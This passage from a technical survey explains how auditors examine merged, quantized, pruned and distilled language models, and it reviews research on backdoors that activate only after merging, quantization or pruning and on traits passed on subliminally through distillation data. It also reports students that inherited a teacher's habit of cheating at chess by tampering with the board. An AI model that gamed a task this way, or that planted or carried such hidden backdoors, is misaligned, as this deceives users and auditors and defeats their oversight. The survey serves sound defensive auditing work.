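The regression returns shares for any model, including one that is not a merge. A close fit proves little, because the common base guarantees a high cosine similarity for almost any mixture. The tool therefore measures how much the mixture improves on the best single candidate:

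gain = 1 − (error of the mixture / error of the best single candidate)

In the two-weight example, the closest single candidate is x₂, which misses y by 0.085. The mixture has no error, so the gain is 1.

| Case | Gain |
|---|---|
| Exact merge | near 1 |
| NeuralPipe (slerp) | 0.78 |
| Merge that somebody fine-tuned afterwards | about 0.4 |
| Threshold for calling a model a merge | 0.30 |
| Sibling fine-tune that is not a merge | about 0.25 |
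| Monarch (dare_ties) | 0.219 |

A sibling scores above zero because adding an irrelevant second candidate reduces the error a little by chance. Monarch is a real merge but scores even lower, because DARE's random deletions leave noise about as large as the task vectors. The tool reports Monarch's shares but labels the result ambiguous. Lowering the threshold to include Monarch would also misclassify ordinary fine-tunes as merges.

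### Missing parents

The recovered recipe depends on which candidates the auditor lists. If the auditor leaves out x₂ in the two-weight example, the regression still gives x₁ a share of 0.3 but assigns the other 0.7 to the base. The only sign of the omission is the poor fit, which misses y by 0.12 and has a gain of just 0.03.

When the missing parent resembles a listed candidate, the tool attributes some of the parent's share to that candidate. AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch. With Monarch and two decoys as candidates, the tool assigned Monarch a share of 1.000. When Monarch's ancestors were listed in its place, the tool assigned one of them 0.44, although it was never an ingredient. The tool did not classify the model as a merge because the gain was low, but the shares alone could have misled an auditor.

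The tool's database covers base models, but merges are usually made from fine-tunes, so the auditor has to find most of the candidate parents elsewhere. The initial scan flags a possible merge only if the suspect matches two different model families, so it misses a merge of several Mistral fine-tunes.

With a complete recipe and all the parents, an auditor can rebuild the merge and subtract it from the suspect model. The remainder should contain only rounding differences, the effects of any random deletions, and changes made after merging. But, as with any poisoned reference, a backdoor inherited from a parent cancels out because it is in both models.

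### Safe parents, unsafe merge

One poisoned parent can be enough to compromise a merge. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) combined one poisoned image classifier with five clean ones. Ordinary backdoors succeeded 89% to 100% of the time before merging but less than 30% afterwards, because merging scales down the poisoned task vector. A backdoor designed to work whatever weight the merge gave the poisoned model succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered images under five merging methods, and accuracy on normal images hardly changed. The backdoor can also affect a task contributed by a clean parent, so an auditor who tested only the poisoned parent's specialty would miss it. For example, a poisoned general-purpose classifier made the merged model label other cars as an Acura RL on 89% to 96% of triggered images.

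Language models are harder to attack in this way. They write one token at a time, so a small disturbance from merging can grow as the answer continues and disrupt the payload. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) overcame this with a single malicious parent optimized for merges its maker could not foresee. They report raising backdoor success from 20% to 100% in experiments covering six merging methods and more than 170 merged models.

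Auditing the parents could still catch a backdoor that already works in one of them. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, split a harmful change between two parents so that its full effect appeared only after merging. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from a standard test set that the models answered harmfully.

| Model family | Original parents | Merge of originals | Modified parents | Merge of modified parents |
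|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 and 8.1 | 1.9 | 26.3 and 29.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 and 1.9 | 3.1 | 23.3 and 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 and 21.9 | 24.0 | 23.1 and 26.2 | 85.4 |

Three of the six modified parents became more harmful by over 20 percentage points, although Li and colleagues call the modified parents about as safe as the originals. An auditor with the original models would notice the increase, but without them a harmfulness rate of 26% might look normal, since an unmodified Mistral parent scored 25%.

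The attack also has practical limits. The attacker has to supply both parents, and whoever merges them has to give them similar shares. With a 90–10 split, the Mistral merge's rate fell to 46.9%. When a merge setting wasn't fixed in advance, Li and colleagues chose the value that produced the most harm, so other merges of the same parents could be safer. The merged model needs no trigger, so an ordinary test of whether it refuses harmful requests would expose the problem.

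A later attack requires only one malicious parent and uses a trigger to activate the harmful behavior. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made malicious parents from three model families. These parents complied with none of 120 harmful requests, with or without the trigger. When they were merged with one or two clean fine-tunes, the resulting models complied with 86% to 96% of triggered requests. Without the trigger, the Qwen merges refused every request, so they would have passed the refusal test that exposes Li and colleagues' merges. Chen and colleagues explain that the malicious parent's weights lie just inside the region where the model refuses, and merging pushes them out of it.

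They also tried a detector that examines individual prompts. Its AUC for telling triggered prompts from untriggered ones was 0.50 to 0.57 on the malicious parents and 0.94 to 1.00 on the merged models. The low scores are unsurprising, since the parents refused both kinds of prompt. On the merged models, the detector could flag the trigger when somebody used it, but the researchers supplied the triggered prompts, so they didn't test whether an auditor could discover an unknown trigger.

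Auditing the parents therefore does not replace auditing the merge. No amount of prompting one of these parents will reveal the behavior, because it does not exist until the weights are combined.

Merges made in good faith need their own tests too. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merges from three base models, adding either a mathematics skill or a fine-tune that removed refusals. On 400 fixed harmful prompts, the mathematics skill made Mistral-7B less safe but not Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The merging method made little difference.

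The Qwen and Llama mathematics merges looked similarly safe on fixed prompts. When Ma and colleagues rewrote the requests with publicly known jailbreak templates, the Qwen merges gave harmful answers to 66% to 76% of them, and the Llama merges to 22% to 24%. Much of the Qwen merges' weakness came from Qwen itself, which was vulnerable before merging. An audit of a merge should therefore include prompts designed to get around refusals.

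### When merging weakens a backdoor

The scaling that defeats ordinary backdoors can also be a defense. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) averaged poisoned text classifiers with other models of the same design trained for the same task. In one sentiment-analysis experiment, averaging with a single clean model reduced attack success from 82–100% to 35–66%. Averaging one clean model with five poisoned ones, each carrying a different backdoor, reduced it further, to 4–48%. That is close to the best possible result, because the clean model alone mistakenly gave the attacker's chosen answer on 4–41% of the same inputs.

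*Lethe* (2025) adopts this idea by merging a clean model into a backdoored language model, and *BadJudge* (2025) uses an equal-weight merge to protect models that grade other models' answers. But dilution is unreliable even against backdoors not designed to survive it. In an experiment from *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024), the attack still succeeded 83% of the time after a standard merge of one clean and one backdoored model.

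Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) analyze dilution in *Backdoor Vectors* by subtracting a clean fine-tune from a backdoored fine-tune for the same task. They call the difference a backdoor vector, b. If the backdoored parent has a share of α in the merge, the merged model contains αb. When they merged one poisoned image classifier with nine clean ones, so that α was 0.1, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell to about 0.2%. The merge-resistant backdoor from *BadMerging* still succeeded 27% of the time on one dataset and 84% on another. A strengthened version that combined several backdoor vectors reached 97% and 99.99%.

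Pawlak and colleagues trace this persistence to triggers that exploit weaknesses the base model already had. These triggers worked even when all the merged models were clean, because every parent had inherited the same weakness. As a defense, they subtracted the backdoor vector of a simple trigger they had made themselves, a white square. This reduced the 84% rate to 67% but hardly affected the strengthened backdoor.

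Merging also dilutes backdoors less when a larger share of the parents is poisoned. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged two poisoned image classifiers with four clean ones. Existing merging methods left average attack success rates of 60% to 99% on the two poisoned tasks. The paper's own method resets weights to the base model's values if they seem sensitive to a trigger. Its attack success rate was still 64%, although it preserved more accuracy than the one method with a lower rate. Clean models had a rate of 33% on the same triggered images, so the backdoors did not cause all of the remaining success.

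Merging siblings cannot dilute a backdoor that came from their base. If every ingredient contains the same backdoor vector b in addition to its other weights c, the merge is

α₁(c₁ + b) + α₂(c₂ + b) + … = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + b

because the shares sum to one. Fine-tuning may have weakened b in some of the parents, but merging does not reduce it any further. To dilute it, an auditor would need a parent from outside the poisoned line, and a model with a different base is usually unsuitable for merging.

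## Quantized models: why the full-precision audit does not carry over

A quantized model, like a merged one, can misbehave even when the models it was made from do not. So an auditor who has tested the full-precision model, with its original 16 or 32 bits per weight, still has to test the smaller quantized file that people will run.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest quantizers lay a grid of evenly spaced values over the weights and move each weight w to the nearest one:

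ŵ = s × round(w / s)

where s is the spacing, or step. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.1 × round(2.6) = 0.3, and so does a weight of 0.34. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 ends up at 0.3.

Suppose a toy model has two weights and refuses a request whenever they add up to less than 0.55. A version with weights of 0.26 and 0.26 refuses, while one with weights of 0.34 and 0.34 complies. Quantization rounds the weights of both versions to 0.3 and 0.3, so both quantized copies comply. An auditor who tested the first version at full precision would approve it, but its users would then run a quantized copy that complies with the request.

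An auditor can't recover the original weights from a quantized copy. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit code has 16, so each code stands for about 4,000 values on average. Software can convert the file back to 16 bits, but this restores only the rounded values. An auditor who has only the quantized file therefore can't check how the source model behaved.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two models with the same quantized copy can behave differently. They move one weight within its rounding interval, which must change the model's output scores. That change could be tiny, so the evidence that a harmful difference fits inside the intervals comes from experiments rather than the proof.

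Quantizers in everyday use are more elaborate, but they all discard information in the same way. INT8 formats use 8 bits per weight, though the popular LLM.int8() keeps unusually large values at 16 bits. NF4 uses 4 bits and places its grid values closer together near zero, where most weights lie. The k-quants in GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp and ollama, fit the grid to each small block of weights.

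### Backdoors that quantization switches on

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in image classifiers. One backdoored classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 11% of triggered images at 32 bits and to 99% at 8 bits. Those backdoors also needed a visual trigger, a white square in the corner of the image. In the later work on language models, quantization is usually the only trigger, so the quantized copy misbehaves on ordinary prompts.

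*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended the attack to language models. In a code security test, a scanner found no vulnerability in 98.0% of the code that a manipulated version of the small model Phi-2 wrote at full precision. At 8 bits, that share fell to 18.5%.

Those quantizers used a fixed rounding rule. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) showed that the more complex k-quants are vulnerable too. At full precision, its manipulated Llama-3.1-8B scored 100% on code security, compared with 71.5% for the original model, so it would have looked more secure in a full-precision audit. When quantized to nine k-quant formats, from 2 to 6 bits, it scored between 11% and 44%. Third parties often make and upload GGUF files, so they can spread such a model unknowingly.

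*AGENTQ* (2026) extends the attack to agents, which act by calling other software. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) puts the manipulation in a LoRA-style adapter, a small add-on to the base model, so trusting the base model is not enough to clear the combined model.

### Changing the quantizer

If a behavior depends on how the weights round, a different quantizer might remove it. Dardini and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on four models with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters. Two of them, NLLB-200 and M2M100, translated military messages from English into Ukrainian, and the planted behavior swapped the terms for friend and foe. Neither model swapped any terms at 16-bit precision. After quantization, NLLB-200 swapped 56% of them at INT8 and 82% at NF4, and M2M100 swapped 83% and 85%.

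The other two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, summarized political texts. Quantization moved their summaries to the right by 0.22 to 0.33 on a classifier's scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers then took models manipulated for INT8 and quantized them in other ways. For the translation models, the table shows the percentage of terms swapped. For the political models, it shows likelihood ratios, where 1 is neutral and higher values favor the planted slant.

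| Model | INT8, the attack's target | NF4 | INT4 and FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.29 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.02 |

Switching to a 4-bit format removed or nearly removed the behavior in every case except NLLB under NF4, where more than half of it survived. A modified attack raised that figure from 46% to 72%, so an attacker who expects a change of quantizer can partly prepare for it.

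Several details weaken these results. The INT4 and FP4 figures agree to three decimals for all four models, which would be surprising for two different grids, so they may come from a single test. M2M100 may have stopped swapping terms because it was no longer translating properly. Under NF4 it scored 8.6 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, while NLLB scored 35.4. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they report both 56% and 84% for NLLB at INT8 without explaining the gap.

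Changing the quantizer can therefore help reveal misbehavior, but it does not reliably remove it. Agreement among quantized copies does not show that a model is safe either. Egashira and colleagues' Llama misbehaved under all nine formats, so the comparison has to include the full-precision version.

### Near-perfect lineage, different behavior

Lineage tests can still identify a quantized copy. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit GGUF file of Mistral-7B with its full-precision parent and got a cosine similarity of 0.998 on the sampled weights, against the 0.003 mentioned earlier for an unrelated model. Their tool first converted the sampled codes back to ordinary numbers and reversed a reordering of attention rows that the GGUF converter introduces. It cannot unpack the 4-bit matrices of another format, GPTQ, but it still ranked the right parent first for a GPTQ file using the remaining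 signals.

By the formula used earlier, a cosine of 0.998 means the rounding error is about 6% as large as the weights. That is roughly three times the size of the whole Nous-Hermes fine-tune, and easily large enough for the model's behavior to change.

The rounding errors from quantization mostly act like random noise in a clean model, but in a manipulated model they combine to produce malicious behavior. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, moved the weights of manipulated models step by step from their full-precision to their quantized values, and the models' behavior gradually changed from harmless to malicious.

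The size of the rounding error also limits what subtraction can reveal. If an auditor subtracts a base model from a 4-bit copy of a light fine-tune, the result is mostly rounding error, which makes anything the fine-tuner planted hard to find. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool has the same difficulty at 4 bits and below, where it labels a plain quantized copy as a fine-tune and notes that it may be either.

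### Testing the file that people will run

The most direct precaution is to test the exact quantized file, with the adapter and software that will be used with it. Dardini and colleagues write that this would have exposed the planted behavior in all of their experiments. But they knew what to look for, and an auditor who never asks a model for code will not notice that it has begun to write insecure code.

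If the source model is available, the auditor can also give the same prompts to the full-precision version and to several quantized ones. This compares the suspect model with itself, so no trusted ancestor is necessary. A large disagreement is evidence of manipulation even if the auditor doesn't know which version to trust. The method misses backdoors that work at every precision, because they produce no disagreement. It also misses a backdoor that depends on precision but also needs a trigger phrase, similar to the white square in Hong and colleagues' images, unless a prompt contains that phrase.

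When someone else made the quantized file, the auditor can repeat the quantization with trusted software and compare the results. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* mentions attacks that alter the rounding through a compromised quantization tool, and this comparison helps against them. A match rules out tampering during quantization but not during training.

These comparisons require time and hardware. Testing nine formats and the original means running the same prompts ten times, and the original of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 GB, compared with 4.4 GB for the Mistral file.

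Comparing a model's full-precision and quantized versions also produces false alarms, because quantization changes clean models too. The accuracy of one of Hong and colleagues' clean image classifiers held at 8 bits but fell from 92.6% to 66.8% at 4 bits. An auditor therefore needs to know how much disagreement is normal for the format. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) found that quantization disturbed the internal values of manipulated models more than those of clean versions of the same models. But this comparison required the clean versions, which an auditor without a reference does not have.

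The way a quantized model's answers differ from the full-precision model's helps distinguish manipulation from rounding error. Rough rounding makes a model get more questions wrong, but it is unlikely to make it promote a restaurant. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a manipulated Gemma-2B inserted a chosen keyword into 0.07% of its answers at full precision and 92.9% at 8 bits, a difference that ordinary rounding error would not explain.

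An auditor who has only the quantized file must use tests that need no comparison, and quantization can weaken those too. *Quantization Blindspots (2025)* tested detectors on ordinary backdoors, which work at any precision. Converting the models to INT8 left the backdoors over 99% effective but reduced the detectors' combined detection rate from 20% to zero. Since 20% was already poor, the drop may reflect only a few cases. At 4 bits, one detector still worked on traffic-sign images but failed completely on another image set.

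### Measured repairs

The simplest repair adds a little random noise to the weights before quantizing, which pushes some of them into a different rounding interval. This works when the noise is the right strength, but Egashira and colleagues found that the best strength for Qwen2.5-3B was ten times that for Llama-3.1-8B. Hong and colleagues found that in image classifiers, noise as large as the rounding error left the backdoor about 98% effective, whereas fine-tuning the whole model removed it.

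Yang and colleagues' method, QVec, pushes each weight away from the value it would round to:

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

where Q(W) is the quantized weight and α sets the strength. Take the weight of 0.26, which rounds to 0.3, and let α be 0.3. The corrected weight is 0.26 − 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.248, which rounds to 0.2 instead. Weights near the middle of an interval still round as before.

On the manipulated Gemma-2B, this returned the keyword rate to 0.07% in all three formats tested. It lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about one point at 8 bits, but from 38.9 to 31.9 under NF4. Yang and colleagues chose α partly by measuring how well the attack still worked, which an auditor who doesn't know the attack can't do. When Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3 in advance, QVec still suppressed most attacks but lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points.

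Seo and colleagues' own method, ReQOR, needs only the full-precision model, its quantized copy and 50 harmless prompts. It runs the quantized model on the prompts and, for each matrix, calculates what the full-precision matrix would have produced from the same input. It then finds the directions in which the two outputs differ most and restores the full-precision result along them:

repaired output = quantized output + (full-precision output − quantized output) × P

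where P is a matrix that keeps only the chosen directions. With 32 directions per matrix, the average model grew from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB.

In tests with four models and three related attacks, ReQOR usually reduced the attack success rate to a few percent, though it remained as high as 12% in the hardest case. The defenses differed most clearly on another type of attack, which succeeded 68% of the time without a defense. Noise reduced this to 59%, QVec to 66%, and ReQOR to 7%. When ReQOR restored every direction it had observed, the rate fell to 0.3%, but this used much more memory.

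None of these attacks was designed to evade ReQOR, and Seo and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. ReQOR also treats the full-precision model as the standard of good behavior, so it would preserve a backdoor that was already active in that model.

### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a model by setting its least important weights to zero. Like quantization, it is many-to-one, since weights of 0.01 and −0.02 can both become 0. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) manipulated five models so that they misbehaved only after pruning. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three of these models answered harmfully, with the figure for the unmodified model in parentheses. Magnitude, SparseGPT and Wanda are pruning methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running models. "2:4" means the method set two of every four consecutive weights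 to zero.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% removed | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 (7.7) | 95.7 (8.0) | 50.7 (25.0) | 76.7 (29.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 (7.3) | 92.3 (9.0) | 19.3 (18.7) | 63.7 (29.3) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 (3.0) | 94.3 (2.7) | 70.7 (17.0) | 75.3 (21.7) |

Ordinary pruning can make a clean model much less safe, so a rise in unsafe answers to 20% or 30% is weak evidence of manipulation. After pruning with SparseGPT, the manipulated Llama looked the same as the clean one, and only the other pruning methods revealed the manipulation. Inserted content is stronger evidence. After pruning, the clean models mentioned the attacker's chosen brand in at most 0.1% of answers, while the manipulated ones mentioned it in 5% to 99.5%.

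SparseGPT uses sample text to determine which weights matter. Using harmful requests paired with refusals as the sample reduced harmful-answer rates at 50% pruning from 36–89% to below 4%, but also lowered scores on general benchmarks by three to four points on average. The same change hardly helped with Wanda.

Quantizing the pruned Qwen model left most of the harmful behavior in place, so an auditor has to test the final file. Fine-tuning that model on ordinary instructions did not help either. Adding examples of refusals brought the rate of harmful behavior close to zero within five training steps, but a user would first have to know which behavior needed repair.

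## Distilled models: traits that pass through training data

Merging, quantization and pruning start from a parent's weights, whereas distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In the simplest version, a developer collects the teacher's answers to many prompts and fine-tunes the student on them. In soft-label distillation, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which gives it much more information than the one token the teacher wrote.

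An auditor can use a student's weights to identify the model it started from, but not a teacher from another family, as in DeepSeek's R1 distillations. Even when teacher and student share a base, similar weights do not show that one was distilled from the other, because any two light fine-tunes of the same base have similar weights.

### Tests for distillation

Text from a distilled model can reveal its teacher even when its weights do not. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a program that assigns texts to model families. The program attributed text from two students distilled from GPT models to the GPT family, although one student started from Qwen3-8B and the other from Llama-3.1-8B.

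Many students go through further training before release, which might erase such traces. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, compare recurring sentence patterns in the student's text with those of each candidate teacher. Their method needs only text and can leave the teacher unidentified. It consistently identified the source of publicly released descendants of distilled models, and the patterns persisted through later preference training and reinforcement learning.

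An auditor needs to know how undistilled models score to attach a false-alarm rate to such a finding. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) train their own comparison models, some on the teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. They measure how well the suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning, then use the comparison models to convert that score to a p-value. In a preliminary result with a single teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3.2-3B students, the test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02.

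Other tests need something an auditor may not have. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) requires an earlier checkpoint of the student, and measures which teacher's outputs the student has shifted toward since then. Shi, Zheng and colleagues' method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs only the student's weights and query access to the candidate teachers, but they tested it on image models, not language models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) and *Watermark Basins* (2026) rely on a secret statistical pattern that a student picks up from the teacher's outputs in training, so they work only if the teacher's owner added the pattern beforehand.

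Identifying the teacher suggests which flaws to test for, although it does not give the auditor weights to subtract from the student's. Some of those flaws can reach the student through training data that shows no sign of them.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data that has nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the original experiment:

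1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model and never sees the system prompt.
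5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often says "owl". The effect also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning. In a version with cats, Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences, and it named the cat 87% of the time, although a person reading the training data would see only numbers.

Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes developed preferences for traits similar to the teacher's instead of the teacher's own. An auditor who knows the teacher's flaw should therefore test the student for similar flaws too.

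### The theorem and its assumptions

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a single training update (a gradient step) on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights either at least partly toward the teacher's or at a right angle to that direction. This is the theorem as *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) restates it.

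The reasoning is short when the student minimizes squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and d the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. The student is still at θ₀, so it has the same J. One gradient step toward the teacher's outputs changes its weights by

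s = η JᵀJd

where η is a positive step size. The overlap between the two changes is

s · d = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

Suppose a model has two weights, and its output on number prompts is their sum. The teacher acquired its trait by raising the first weight by 0.1, so its output is 0.1 higher than the student's. Training the student to match that output raises both of its weights, say by 0.05 each, because the output doesn't show which weight the teacher changed. The student now has half of the teacher's change to the first weight, along with an unrelated change to the second. If the output on number prompts depended only on the second weight, the two models' outputs would already match, and training would not change the student.

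The theorem assumes identical starting weights, changes small enough for this linear approximation, and a single step of ordinary gradient descent. It gives no estimate of how much of the trait transfers. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem gives no guarantee for a long training run, or once the teacher has moved far from its starting weights. The theorem also does not rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

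Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. They trained a teacher to classify digits, then trained a student only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

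On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly toward better digit classification, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Removing that component reduced accuracy to 10%, though the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. So the effect described by the theorem can accumulate over a full training run, at least in a network this small.

### A backdoor and a habit of cheating

A love of owls is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., October 2026) showed that more complex behavior can also transfer through training data.

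The researchers first trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. It answered in French on 95.5% of the female-name prompts it had trained on, and never did so without a female name. The teacher then continued 200,000 lists of numbers, and the researchers kept about 90,000 continuations that were much more likely to come from the teacher than from the untuned model. The student, another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next number token.

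After this training, three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names. The rate for female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across students. It was 20.2% for female names the teacher had never seen, so the students had learned part of the general rule. Their training data had contained neither the trigger nor the payload.

Selecting the most characteristic answers and training on probabilities probably helped the transfer. A student trained on the numbers without the probabilities needed 4.5 million sequences. It peaked at 17.0% and had dropped to 8.5% by its last checkpoint.

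Dubiński and colleagues tested cheating in a chess environment where a model can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. They made a Qwen3.6-27B teacher cheat by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal values. Three students learned from the teacher's probabilities on 100,000 number sequences. Over 64 games each, the students cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the untuned model. Control students, trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher or from randomly steered ones, did so in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not by itself make a model cheat.

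### Steering vectors and low-rank training

A steering vector may also explain how the owl experiment works. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026) that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a vector added to its internal values. They estimated this vector as the difference between the model's average internal values with the cat prompt and with a neutral one.

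The vector makes the teacher fonder of cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. A student trained on those numbers can imitate the shift by learning a similar vector, which also makes it fonder of cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, the trait barely transferred. When they added the vector without the prompt, the trait did transfer. Undoing the change along the learned vector in the finished student removed more than half of the trait.

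They reported that the effect depends on low-rank training, such as LoRA, which restricts the change in each matrix to a few directions, whose number is called the rank. In three models, full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, did not transfer the preference. LoRA also failed to transfer it when trained with plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found no transfer under full fine-tuning and reported that intermediate ranks worked best.

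Later experiments contradict the claim that low-rank training is necessary. Feng and colleagues found that the advantage of intermediate ranks disappeared when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. With 25,800 examples, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat only 3% of the time, but with 500,000 different examples the preference transferred strongly. Plain gradient descent also transferred the preference when there was enough data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*) combined full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent and observed transfer in a model with 160 million parameters.

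Low-rank training thus makes it easier for simple preferences to transfer, but they can also transfer under full fine-tuning. The French backdoor may be different, because when Feng and colleagues repeated that experiment, the backdoor did not transfer under full fine-tuning at any learning rate they tried. However, they ran that setting with only one random seed.

A single vector may not explain everything that transfers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Steering with the best single vector they found reached 48.8%. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time, while steering produced no correct answers.

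Test conditions can also hide a transferred trait. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when it was empty. An auditor should therefore test the student with its default system prompt as well as an empty one.

### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

All of these tests check for a trait that the researcher already knows. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduced STIFLE, a method that does not require knowing the trait in advance. The teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. Subtracting the base model's weights from each copy's weights gives one update per copy. The method assumes that the teacher's trait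 appears to about the same extent in every update, while useful skills vary with the task.

It estimates the trait's direction as

u ∝ S⁻¹m

where m is the average update and S measures how the updates vary around it. In effect, this divides the average in each direction by its variance. Suppose four updates contain the trait in amounts 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and a skill in amounts 2, 2, 6 and 6. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average update points mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 4. Dividing gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait.

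Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true direction if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and does not vary with any of them. To test this, they created seven new tasks. Five asked the teacher to continue lists of colors, names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals, and the other two asked it to reason about common-sense questions and to summarize news stories. They also reused the number sequence, code and mathematical reasoning tasks from the original work. All the students were copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with small LoRA add-ons, and all the traits were animal preferences.

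For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks. Removing it from the held-out student suppressed the animal preference with almost no loss of task performance. Strengthening it made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so someone who didn't know the trait could identify it from those answers.

STIFLE needs the base model to compute the updates, and the teacher must share that base for the trait to transfer as the method assumes. It also needs several datasets from the same teacher, so an auditor with only one finished student can't run it. It always returns some direction, which may be harmless. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work, and a backdoor might well violate the consistency assumption.

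An auditor with one student and its base can use a simpler tool from Madl, which looks for words that have become unusually likely. In these experiments, a company or product name could become likely even though training had excluded it, because related words carried the preference. But the tool can detect only traits tied to particular words. A tendency to agree with false statements also transferred, at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

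### Teachers from another family

Subliminal transfer is more likely when the teacher and student share a base model, but the auditor can then subtract the base's weights from those of both models. The auditor can't make this comparison when the teacher comes from a different model family. In most experiments with number sequences or ordinary text, much less of the trait transferred between families.

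| Experiment | Same base | Different base |
|---|---|---|
| Cat preference from 1 million number sequences (Feng and colleagues) | Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of answers | Llama student did so in a few percent |
| Letter counting from unrelated text (Dubiński and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% | Accuracy was 9.8% before and 9.5% after |
| Animal preferences from number sequences (Tang and colleagues) | 97% of Pythia students and 86% of OLMo students exceeded every control | 14% of students did so between Pythia and OLMo |

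The Llama student never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training, so naming it in even a few percent of answers afterward is a real effect. In the last row, chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of the students above every control. These results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that transfer requires shared starting weights.

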